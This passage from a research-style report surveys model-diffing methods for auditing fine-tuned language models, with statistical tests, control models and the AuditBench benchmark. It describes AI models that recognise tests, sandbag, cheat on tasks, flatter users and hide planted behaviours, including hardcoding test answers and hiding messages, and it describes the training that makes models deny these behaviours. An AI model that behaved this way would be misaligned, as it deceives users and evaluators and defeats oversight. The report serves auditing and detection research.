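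Other researchers replicated the main result on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, using crosscoders that read all the layers of a single model. Of the active features that changed direction on both routes, 71 per cent were related to the backdoor. The share is probably high because half of their training examples contained the backdoor. They also counted any feature as related if its top five tokens came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. A feature for the word "HATE" would therefore count, although Bricken's team found such features without a backdoored model.

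The replication also found that the two routes do not end with the same features. Some features were related to the backdoor at the end of one route and to something else at the end of the other, so an auditor should inspect both routes.

### Predicting the end of a run

A developer would prefer to discover a bad effect early in training, before paying for the rest of the run. Goodfire tested whether logit diff amplification could reveal such effects early, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, from several points in its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers gave the model one request, taken from real chatbot conversations, for something harmful to say when you expect your parents to throw a huge birthday party.

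| Share of the run completed | Sampling | Responses that complied |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ordinary | 0 in 50,000 |
| 5% | Ordinary | 0 in 50,000 |
| 5% | Amplified, α = 20 | 1 in 25 |
| 30% | Ordinary | 1 in 300 |
| 100% | Ordinary | 1 in 100 |

An α of 20 adds 21 times the change in logits to the reference model's logits. If logits changed linearly during training, 21 times the change after 5 per cent of the run would be 105 per cent of the final change, so the amplified model would closely resemble the finished one. Real training is less regular, and the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one. Still, this calculation is a sensible way to choose a starting α for forecasting a run.

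The absence of compliant answers in 50,000 samples is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goodfire again used nucleus sampling at 0.95, along with a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If the first word of a refusal had a probability of 99 per cent, nucleus sampling would exclude every other first word, and the model would refuse every time even in 50 million samples. The early checkpoint may therefore have been much closer to complying than it appeared. To check, the developer could take a compliant answer from the amplified model and compute its log-probability under the starting model and the early checkpoint, which requires no sampling.

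One prompt is enough to show that an early checkpoint's logits can contain a change that ordinary sampling misses, but not how often amplification correctly predicts the finished model's behaviour. On other prompts, amplification might reveal behaviours that the finished model never develops, and nobody knows how many. Goodfire also does not explain how it chose the prompt. If the researchers picked it because the finished model complied, they already knew there was a change to find. A better test would be to amplify an early checkpoint on several hundred prompts, record the predicted changes, finish the run and count how many appear in the finished model.

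The behaviour was also mild. One compliant answer was "Your birthday is meaningless", and another insulted the user and then politely declined to say anything harmful. A model that is less cautious about a rude joke would not necessarily help with something dangerous.

### Checkpoints of Claude

Anthropic compared an early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final model before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one checkpoint and verified that it worked about as well on others. They then ran both versions on several sets of prompts, averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, and ranked the features by how much their averages had risen.

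A feature for fake or suspicious content had one of the five largest increases on all four sets of scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and the largest on two. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also rose. On one set, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the rise there cannot come from Claude's remarks about being tested. However, that set closely resembled scenarios used in training, so Claude may have learned to recognise a kind of text it had seen often.

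Features hardly changed on the first control set, pretraining documents, so the rise was not a general drift. They changed a lot on the second, random chat questions, but mostly in response to the conversation's formatting.

The researchers also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, which increased misbehaviour in some tests. Even in the worst case, though, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. The increase in misbehaviour is stronger evidence that test awareness had improved some of the model's scores than the rise in the features during training alone.

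On a sycophancy test, the feature that rose most was for explanatory technical language, and one for encyclopaedic content came fourth. Anthropic connects this with behavioural tests in which the model had become less sycophantic, and suggests that it may have learned to explain facts instead of agreeing. But a feature for "helpful, accommodating assistant responses" came second, so without the behavioural tests an auditor could just as easily have concluded that the model had become more sycophantic.

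Anthropic repeated the comparison on several checkpoints of each of its next two Opus models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that features for hedging and for scientific explanations of the paranormal became more active on sycophancy prompts, while one for appreciation and empathy became less active. A feature for blunt speech rose substantially during training, which fits the bluntness that amplification exaggerated in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A feature for storytelling rose on the scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic considers the significance unclear, but the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction.

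Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no especially concerning pattern. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests, and features for science-fiction AIs became less active on misbehaviour scenarios.

The two cards contain little information about when these changes happened, which is the main thing a series of checkpoints could add. One exception is a feature in Claude Opus 4.5 that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" and rose early in post-training.

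For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also compared task scores across checkpoints to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. It found eight tasks, out of about 200, on which an earlier checkpoint clearly beat a later one. Three drops came from more frequent refusals, two were on tasks where every checkpoint still did well, and one came from a quirk in how the model handled short contexts. Anthropic did not fully explain the last two but thought them benign, and it warns that subtle sandbagging could escape this check. Log-ratios might help with such cases. If the correct answer's log-probability kept rising while the score fell, the model would probably still have the knowledge.

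A more basic problem is that a feature whose activation rises between two checkpoints may not do the same thing in both. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers took transcripts in which the finished model had misbehaved, cut each one just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and the finished model continue. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were clearly more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. But the researchers could not trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during training, and that effect had no clear relationship to the change in the feature's activation.

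In some cases a much simpler method worked. The researchers searched the training data for phrases or commands typical of the bad behaviour and found examples that had rewarded something very similar. Checkpoints could narrow down which part of the data to search.

Anthropic still studies its models' internals, but model diffing has become less prominent. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on white-box analyses but none devoted to model diffing.

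### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Jiralerspong and Bricken have suggested that comparing the model with its predecessor could have revealed the problem in advance.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

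The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, but this was weak evidence because users' approval was also part of the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

Changes that look harmless separately can have a large combined effect, which is easier to see in logits. Suppose a model opens with flattery 2 per cent of the time, and each of three changes adds 1 to the log-odds of doing so. Any one of them raises the rate only to 5 per cent, but all three together raise it to 29 per cent. A developer who had measured the three shifts in logits could have predicted the combined rate before combining the changes. If the combined model flattered more than predicted, the changes must have interacted,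 as OpenAI's explanation suggests they did.

A comparison would probably have shown a difference, since the change was large enough for users to notice within days. But OpenAI might not have recognised the difference as a fault, because the update was supposed to change the model's personality and the company's testers had already noticed the new tone and style. A list of tokens that had become more likely, such as "great" and "absolutely", might have looked like evidence that the update was working. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that a feature for accommodating responses can become more active even in a model that is becoming less sycophantic.

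OpenAI already had one warning and decided not to act on it. A second warning might have changed that decision, especially if it had included examples of the model praising a terrible plan, but we can't tell from the published account. The account mentions no comparison of token probabilities or activations, and outsiders cannot make a full comparison because GPT-4o's weights are not public.

OpenAI could use its own records to test the claim that model diffing could have prevented the release of the April update to GPT-4o. By the time it withdrew that update, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It could compare each version with the one before, give the results to auditors who don't know which update is which, and ask which ones they would have held back. If they chose only the April update, that would be good evidence for the claim.

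## Deciding whether a difference is evidence

Since even harmless fine-tuning changes a model, an auditor has to decide which differences are evidence of a fault.

### The likelihood-ratio test

To tell whether the fine-tuned model F or the reference model R wrote a text y in response to a prompt x, an auditor can use the likelihood ratio F(y | x) / R(y | x). Its logarithm is the text's total log-ratio.

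If F wrote the text, each token adds KL(F‖R) to the logarithm of the ratio on average, which was 0.145 nats in the essay example. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so if every position were like that one, the ratio would reach 1,000 to 1 after 6.91 / 0.145, or about 48 tokens on average. If R wrote the text, the logarithm falls by KL(R‖F) per token on average, which was 0.072 nats in the example, so reaching 1,000 to 1 in R's favour would take about 96 tokens. Real fine-tuning often leaves most positions almost unchanged. If only one position in ten diverged as much as the example, the 48 tokens would become about 480.

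The auditor can check the ratio after every token and stop once it is large enough. If R wrote the text, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the text is. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on this property, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945. The paper's method lets an auditor choose which cases to test next based on earlier results without losing the guarantee.

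A statistical test for any difference is a good way to find out which of two known models is behind an interface, but it tests the wrong hypothesis for auditing a fine-tune. The auditor already knows that the model was fine-tuned, so they learn nothing from rejecting the hypothesis that nothing changed. A model trained on harmless tax questions would fail the test just as decisively as one that had also learned to flatter, and more text would only make the failure more certain.

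The useful null hypothesis is that the model changed only as its declared training would change it.

### Control models

To test that hypothesis, the auditor needs to know what the declared training does. The most direct way is to repeat it. For the tax-law model, the auditor could fine-tune several control models from the same reference on clean tax questions, measure the same thing in each, and see whether the suspect stands out. A simple p-value is

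p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + number of controls).

With five controls this cannot go below 0.17, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how much unrelated fine-tunes have in common. Khilar trained some small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, and others to agree with the user whenever the prompt contained a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar measured how strongly the change in each model's weights acts on every token in the vocabulary. The scores of two unrelated models trained without a trigger had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what stands out in such a ranking is a property of the base model.

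Khilar's remedy is to standardise each token separately:

z(v) = [score(v) − average score of v among clean models] / standard deviation of v among clean models.

In all three cases tested with both scores, the standardised score recovered the trigger and the raw score did not. The same correction should help with log-ratios. A code fragment that becomes more likely after every fine-tune would have a high average log-ratio among the controls, so its z-score would be unremarkable.

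The controls have to match the suspect's training recipe. When Khilar included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of six clean models set off false alarms. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model. The subject of the training seemed to matter less, since controls trained on an unrelated task also worked. That probably doesn't apply to output probabilities, because controls trained on cookery would leave all of a tax model's tax vocabulary looking suspicious.

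Petrowitsch and colleagues used a stricter control. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. These controls overturned two apparent successes. Refusal words had seemed to reveal a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but in the version trained with low-rank adapters, the same words ranked just as high in the control, which had also been trained to refuse. A new method for finding triggers in the weights also ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had found text that the model learned to recognise, which does not necessarily change the model's behaviour.

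An outside auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot build such a control, but researchers who test detection methods can. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier work that tested model diffing this way, so in some published successes the method may have detected the fine-tuning rather than the fault.

### A sequential test with a tolerance

Another way to allow for harmless change is to decide in advance how much of it to accept. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this with sampled text alone. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the earlier model's score b and the later model's score b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on the scores from earlier prompts, tries to tell the two models apart. The test works like a gambler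 who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the models differ. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by

S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε),

and the test reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5 per cent.

The tolerance ε is the largest difference that the auditor is willing to ignore. Richter and colleagues measure the difference as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind could produce. If the true gap is no more than ε, the average of S is at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The wealth then does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore look at the result after every prompt and stop at any time.

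If the gap is exactly 0.1 on every prompt, the wealth passes 20 after 32 prompts with ε at zero and after 67 with ε at 0.05. With ε at 0.1, it never passes 20.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, saving ten checkpoints of each along the way. With the test's tolerance set to zero, 2,000 samples were enough to detect even the least changed checkpoints of Llama 3 almost 80 per cent of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. They also repeated a standard test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every new batch of data, which is a mistake because it produces more false alarms. For two of the three models, this gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8.3 per cent). With so few runs, the experiment is weaker evidence against repeated testing than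 the mathematics is.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, and toxicity rose in every case. One model, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version of Llama 3 trained to refuse less. The test detected all five models at a tolerance of 0.0038, the difference that new sampling settings make in the original model. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each model's true distance from the original.

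The choice of ε therefore decides what a positive result means. An auditor could make the result more useful by setting ε to the distance between the reference and a clean control. A positive result would then be evidence that the audited model is further from the reference than the control is. It would still not show whether the change is bad. In another experiment, the test detected a difference in translation quality after about 100 samples in nearly every run, because the second model translated much better. The test also needs a scoring function for the behaviour being audited, and Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

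Later work extends the betting approach. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses a similar wealth process with a tolerance to judge model updates. It combines cheap predicted scores with fewer real labels and chooses which prompts are worth paying to label. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), which cites Richter and colleagues, applies betting to continuous monitoring.

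### Scoring a phrase instead of counting it

*Behavioral Canaries* shows how much more precise it is to score a phrase than to count it. The trigger is a marker in a planted document, and the telltale phrase is an odd string, such as eleven random capital letters. The auditors score the string at the point in an answer where it would appear, and average the difference the marker makes over many documents.

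On one dataset the average difference was about 0.08 nats, which makes the string only 8 per cent more likely. If its probability rose from 1 per cent to 1.08 per cent, an auditor who counted appearances would need more than 200,000 responses with the marker, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Each response shows only whether the string appeared, and in nearly all of them it doesn't. Scoring the string gives its exact probability in one pass. Comparing the same document with and without the marker also cancels most of the variation between documents.

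Training runs vary, so an audit can be unreliable even when it measures each model precisely. The researchers trained 50 models with the documents and 50 without, and set the threshold so that 10 per cent of the models trained without them would exceed it. They detected 67 per cent of the models trained with the documents, with a confidence interval from 33 to 77 per cent. Some of those models had not picked up enough of the habit to be detected, and scoring more documents would not have changed that.

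The auditor also has to choose the phrase in advance, which is easy when the auditor planted it. When testing for sycophancy, it would be safer to score several openings, such as "You're right" and "That's correct", on the same prompts.

### Checking the declared training data

An auditor may also suspect that the developer used undeclared data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* offers a test for this, provided the auditor has the documents in question.

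The method splits each document into chunks and computes several statistics for each, such as how well the model predicts its least predictable tokens. A logistic regression, fitted on documents whose status the auditor knows, combines a chunk's statistics into one score, which approximates a log-likelihood ratio between "trained on" and "not trained on". The auditor then gets a p-value for each chunk by comparing its score with those of chunks from documents that were certainly not in the training data. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks. This function is very large when p is small. If one chunk in eight has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the average is about 40, whereas an ordinary average of the p-values would be an unremarkable 0.44. Finally, the auditor ranks the document's score among those of documents known not to be in the training data, using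 the same formula as for control models above.

The researchers tested this on a small Llama model fine-tuned on about 90,000 medical questions and answers. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the combined score identified 53 per cent of the training records. The average log-ratio alone identified 1.5 per cent, barely more than the 1 per cent expected by chance. It probably did poorly because training on medical answers makes all similar answers more probable, including ones that were not in the training data. On synthetic web-style text the gap was smaller, with the combined score identifying 15 per cent and the average log-ratio 10 per cent.

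Showing that a model had trained on part of a collection was much easier than identifying which part. When half the documents in a collection of synthetic texts came from the training data, the test for the whole collection succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time, but the method identified less than a third of the training documents.

These results depend on a fair comparison group. For the medical records, the method was meant to ensure that no more than 10 per cent of the documents it listed as training data were listed wrongly. When the researchers filled the comparison group with unusually long answers, the error rate rose above 10 per cent in collections with few training records. Control models need to be chosen with the same care, because an unrelated difference between them and the audited model can be mistaken for a fault.

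### Searching a large vocabulary

Suppose an auditor tests each of 100,000 tokens at a significance level of 1 per cent. Even if nothing is wrong, the test will flag about 1,000 of them. A rise of four standard deviations would be very strong evidence for a token chosen in advance, but among 100,000 tokens, about three would rise that much by chance if the noise were normally distributed.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent, each token would need a p-value below 0.0000005, or a rise of about 4.9 standard deviations. Richter and colleagues suggest the same correction for testing several behaviours with separate tolerances. An auditor who wants a list of leads and can accept some false ones can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds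 the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/m, and keeps that result and all those before it. On average, at most a share q of the list is then false, provided that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. The training-data framework uses this procedure to list suspicious documents.

A simpler approach with control models is to run the entire search on each control, record its highest score, and require the suspect's highest score to exceed all of those. Khilar similarly sets the alarm threshold at the largest value from any held-out clean model. Comparing highest scores accounts for the size of the vocabulary. It also accounts for related tokens such as "cake", "Cake" and "cakes", which tend to rise together and are not three separate findings.

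Neighbouring positions are not independent either. Diff Mining's 30,000 contexts come from only 1,000 texts. If a token is among the most raised in 5 per cent of contexts, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points for 30,000 independent contexts but 0.69 if all the positions in a text behave alike. The auditor should therefore resample whole texts, not single positions, when estimating the uncertainty. (The likelihood ratio for a single response does not have this problem, since each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account.)

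Finding tokens in one half of the texts and testing them on the other half removes flukes that come from a particular set of texts. Quirks of a particular training run appear in both halves, so only controls can reveal them.

Language-model judges add a further risk because they can usually find a theme in a list of tokens. Claude flagged suspicious features even in Bricken and colleagues' control model. Judges should therefore also see results from clean models, without being told which ones are clean. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that a language model reviewing one-page summaries of weight changes flagged 2.2 per cent of the clean ones and 85 per cent of the backdoored ones.

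### Base rates

Whether to believe an alarm also depends on how common bad models are. Suppose that 1 per cent of fine-tuned models have a hidden fault, and that an audit detects 60 per cent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Only 60 of the 159 flagged models, or 38 per cent, are faulty, because faults are rare. The alarm is still strong evidence of a fault, since it is 60 times as likely for a faulty model as for a sound one. It raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 60:99.

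*Behavioral Canaries* gives the general formula:

share of flags that are right = detection rate · π / [detection rate · π + false-alarm rate · (1 − π)],

where π is the share of models that are faulty. In its experiment half the models were guilty, and 87 per cent of flags were right. If only 1 per cent were guilty, the same test would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more faults. In the example, raising detection from 60 to 100 per cent would increase the chance that a flag is right from 38 to 50 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent would increase it to 86 per cent. If a second test with the same error rates also raised a flag, the chance would rise from 38 to 97 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Two methods that both react to unusual tax vocabulary would not meet this condition, because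 they would raise the same false alarms.

Showing that false alarms are rare requires many clean models as controls. After Khilar's rescaling, none of the six clean models set off an alarm, but this would happen 5 per cent of the time even if the true false-alarm rate were 39 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent requires about 300 clean models without a single alarm. Few auditors can test that many, so they should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

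### From a flagged token to a confirmed behaviour

Suppose "absolutely" is high on the token list for the tax-law model and has risen more than in any control. The auditor could continue as follows.

1. Write down a specific hypothesis before running anything else, such as "the model agrees more often with users who state a false tax rule". The auditor should also decide what result would count against it.
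2. Write new prompts that played no part in finding the token. Two hundred could state a false rule, and another two hundred a true one, to tell sycophancy from mere politeness.
3. Run the suspect, the reference and the controls on the same prompts with ordinary sampling, not amplification. The auditor can also score fixed openings such as "You're right" in every model, in case the effect is too weak to count.
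4. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and have someone grade them who does not know the hypothesis. If a language model does the grading, a person should check a sample.
5. Compare the suspect with the controls, and use the reference to see how much the declared training changed by itself.

Suppose the reference agrees with 20 of the 200 false rules, twenty clean controls each agree with 18 to 29, and the suspect agrees with 62. The p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and the suspect is far above the controls' range. The auditor has good evidence that something other than ordinary tax training made the model sycophantic. If the controls had each agreed with 50 to 70, the sycophancy would be a side effect of training on tax questions. The company would still need to fix it, but the auditor would have no reason to think the company had trained the model on anything else.

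## How often the methods find planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how often an audit works by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking people who do not know about it to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of this kind, in which four teams audited one model. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew the scores were mistaken. It also did things that it believed reward models score highly but that its training had never rewarded, which suggests a general aim rather than just a set of separate habits.

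Three of the four teams found the objective. The techniques that Marks and colleagues describe include searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its activations with sparse autoencoders. They also describe having the model write the user's side of a conversation, since a model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

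Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Even if the teams were independent, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams can't repeat the game because they now know the answer, and another behaviour might be much harder to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that in a later game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), exchanging text with the models was not enough to tell which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests.

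AuditBench replaces the human teams with an investigator agent, which can start afresh any number of times, and the single model with 56.

### The AuditBench models

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays an invented assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Two of the behaviours are forms of sycophancy, in which models either flatter every user or defer to users who are wrong. A few are closer to backdoors because they appear only in a particular situation. For example, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally, and others hide messages about AI welfare in their output when the task looks like synthetic data generation. Other models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or respond to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests.

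The researchers installed each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcript distillation** trained the model on 3,000 conversations generated to demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** trained it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

The models were then trained not to confess. The training data came from a separate language model that was told to play PRISM-4 with the behaviour and keep it secret. An automated attacker questioned this model, and another model rewrote its answers to remove any admissions. Half of the models were trained on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, and the other half with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which rewards the rewritten answers and penalises the original admissions. Two ways of installing 14 behaviours and two ways of hiding them give 56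 models.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the last training step, KTO, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and models trained on transcripts on about 9 per cent. After KTO, these rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent.

### What the investigator agent found

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model in all 13 configurations and has one other tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to make ten guesses. A run succeeds if a language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model in every configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

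| Added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without chat markers. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the response. The scaffolded versions use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and they return all the results. The remaining tools examine or change the model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words).

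AuditBench did not include logit diffing among its 13 configurations, and none of its tools let the agent compare the model with the original Llama. Its main results therefore provide a baseline that per-token comparison would have to beat, but they do not test the method.

The scoring is also generous because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent that always included flattery among its ten guesses would succeed on every flattery model. Every model tested has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none.

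Success depended more on how a model learned its behaviour than on the choice of tool. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with supervised concealment and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the transcript-trained models. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

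Text completion works on document-trained models because they have learned to predict documents about PRISM-4's behaviour and may write one when given a suitable opening. Contrastive Decoding Diffing probably benefits from this tendency too, so its good results may not carry over to models trained on conversations.

With chat alone, the agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion because the models showed them in ordinary responses, but it found deference in only 17 of 64 runs. With Petri's transcripts it found deference in 41, probably because Petri holds longer conversations, which give a user more chances to be wrong. An auditor looking for sycophancy should therefore not assume that a model that never flatters users is willing to correct them.

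An auditor can find a trigger without guessing it, for example with the behaviour that appears only with Anthropic's researchers. When asked to write user messages, the models often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with supervised concealment and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

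### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri's team also tested what each tool revealed when no agent was involved. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap. This gap had several causes. Agents given plain text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. Agents given Petri's transcripts relied on them too much and questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads.

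Even relevant evidence can be too vague. In a model that hardcodes test answers, a sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was cheating on tests. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

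Token lists and amplified responses would probably cause similar problems, because the lists often give only a topic and amplification also exaggerates harmless changes. A diffing tool for agents should perhaps return a batch of follow-up prompts with both models' answers, as the scaffolded tools do.

AuditBench also originally contained a fault that nobody had planted. In the data for KTO, an average of 11.2 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's response should have been. The models trained on this data sometimes finished a response and then continued writing as the user. The worst model did this in 66.3 per cent of its responses on one test. The researchers noticed the fault when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts. After they corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, the rate on that test fell to 0.6 per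 cent, and the remaining cases were false positives.

Log-ratios should quickly reveal a fault such as a model failing to end its responses, because the end-of-response token would become much less likely where a response should end. But the auditor would have to score complete conversations, including their turn markers, because Diff Mining's usual text, the first 30 tokens of a web page, contains no places where a response should end.

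The team used model diffing only after the retraining, to check three of the new models. They compared the models' sampled answers and average activations with those of the original Llama. They found no more invented user messages, but the models sometimes made up facts, such as PRISM-4's number of parameters.

### Weight truncation and adversarial decoding

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, uses the original model on AuditBench. It tests one method that needs the weights and another that needs only the logits.

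The first is called SVD rank truncation. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the difference as a sum of simple parts:

W_F − W_R = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part responds to one direction in its input, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u, with strength σ. The auditor adds only the strongest part to the original weights, giving a new model with weights W_R + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The auditor hopes that this part contains the planted behaviour and the weaker parts contain the training to hide it, so that the new model has the behaviour without the concealment.

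*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about the same method, explains the reasoning. The researchers measured how concentrated each difference is by its stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. With strengths of 10, 3 and 1, for example, the stable rank is 110 / 100, or 1.1. For the AuditBench models they examined, most values were between 1 and 2, so one part did most of the work. (*Watch the Weights*, a paper on monitoring fine-tuned models, also links the strongest parts of a weight difference to newly learned behaviour.)

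Each truncated model answered 15 prompts asking about unusual traits, and GPT-5 used the answers to make ten guesses at the planted behaviour. The method succeeded on 85 to 98 per cent of the document-trained models and 18 to 38 per cent of the transcript-trained ones. One truncated model, whose planted behaviour was to praise Anthropic's researchers, said that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations. The full fine-tuned model had answered the same prompt with a bland remark about hedging too much.

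These figures are not directly comparable with AuditBench's, because GPT-5 is a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 and it read fixed answers instead of asking its own questions. A fairer control would have GPT-5 read the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 prompts. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much the truncation contributed.

AuditBench also suits this method unusually well. It trained the behaviour and the concealment as two separate low-rank adapters and added them together, so the weight difference is the sum of the two parts that truncation is meant to separate. If a developer trained both at once, truncation might separate them less cleanly.

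The post suggests that truncation works better after document training because those models confessed much more readily before they learned concealment. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it should reveal little in a model that never learned to describe its behaviour. The amount of training may also matter. At a batch size of eight, 40,000 documents take 5,000 updates, while 6,000 transcripts take only 750. The extra updates may make the behaviour more likely to dominate the strongest part of the difference in a document-trained model.

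The results also varied by behaviour. Truncation often revealed deference and emotional bonding, but did poorly on behaviours that need a particular context, such as hiding messages in synthetic data. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases from the auditing game, keeping one part of each difference revealed none of the biases. Keeping two or three parts revealed three biases, with up to ten guesses allowed. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of these biases, but finding a related word is much easier than describing a bias correctly.

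The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, is a form of logit diff amplification. It brings out tokens that fine-tuning affected but that ordinary sampling still excludes as too unlikely. The paper reports that adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation on AuditBench. This result is probably the most direct evidence that token probabilities can reveal hidden behaviours in models trained to deny them.

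Adversarial decoding can also work without the original model by using a "safety-prompted" reference, a model instructed to behave safely. Suppose the auditor creates one by giving the suspect model itself such an instruction, s. The amplified logits are then

z(v | x) = z_F(v | x) + α · [z_F(v | x) − z_F(v | s, x)].

In the essay example, the fine-tuned model gives "good", "fine" and "brilliant" probabilities of 65, 25 and 10 per cent. If an instruction to be accurate changes these to 70, 28 and 2, amplification with an α of 1 raises "brilliant" to 38 per cent. Amplification against the original model gave 55 per cent at the same strength, so the substitute loses only part of the effect.

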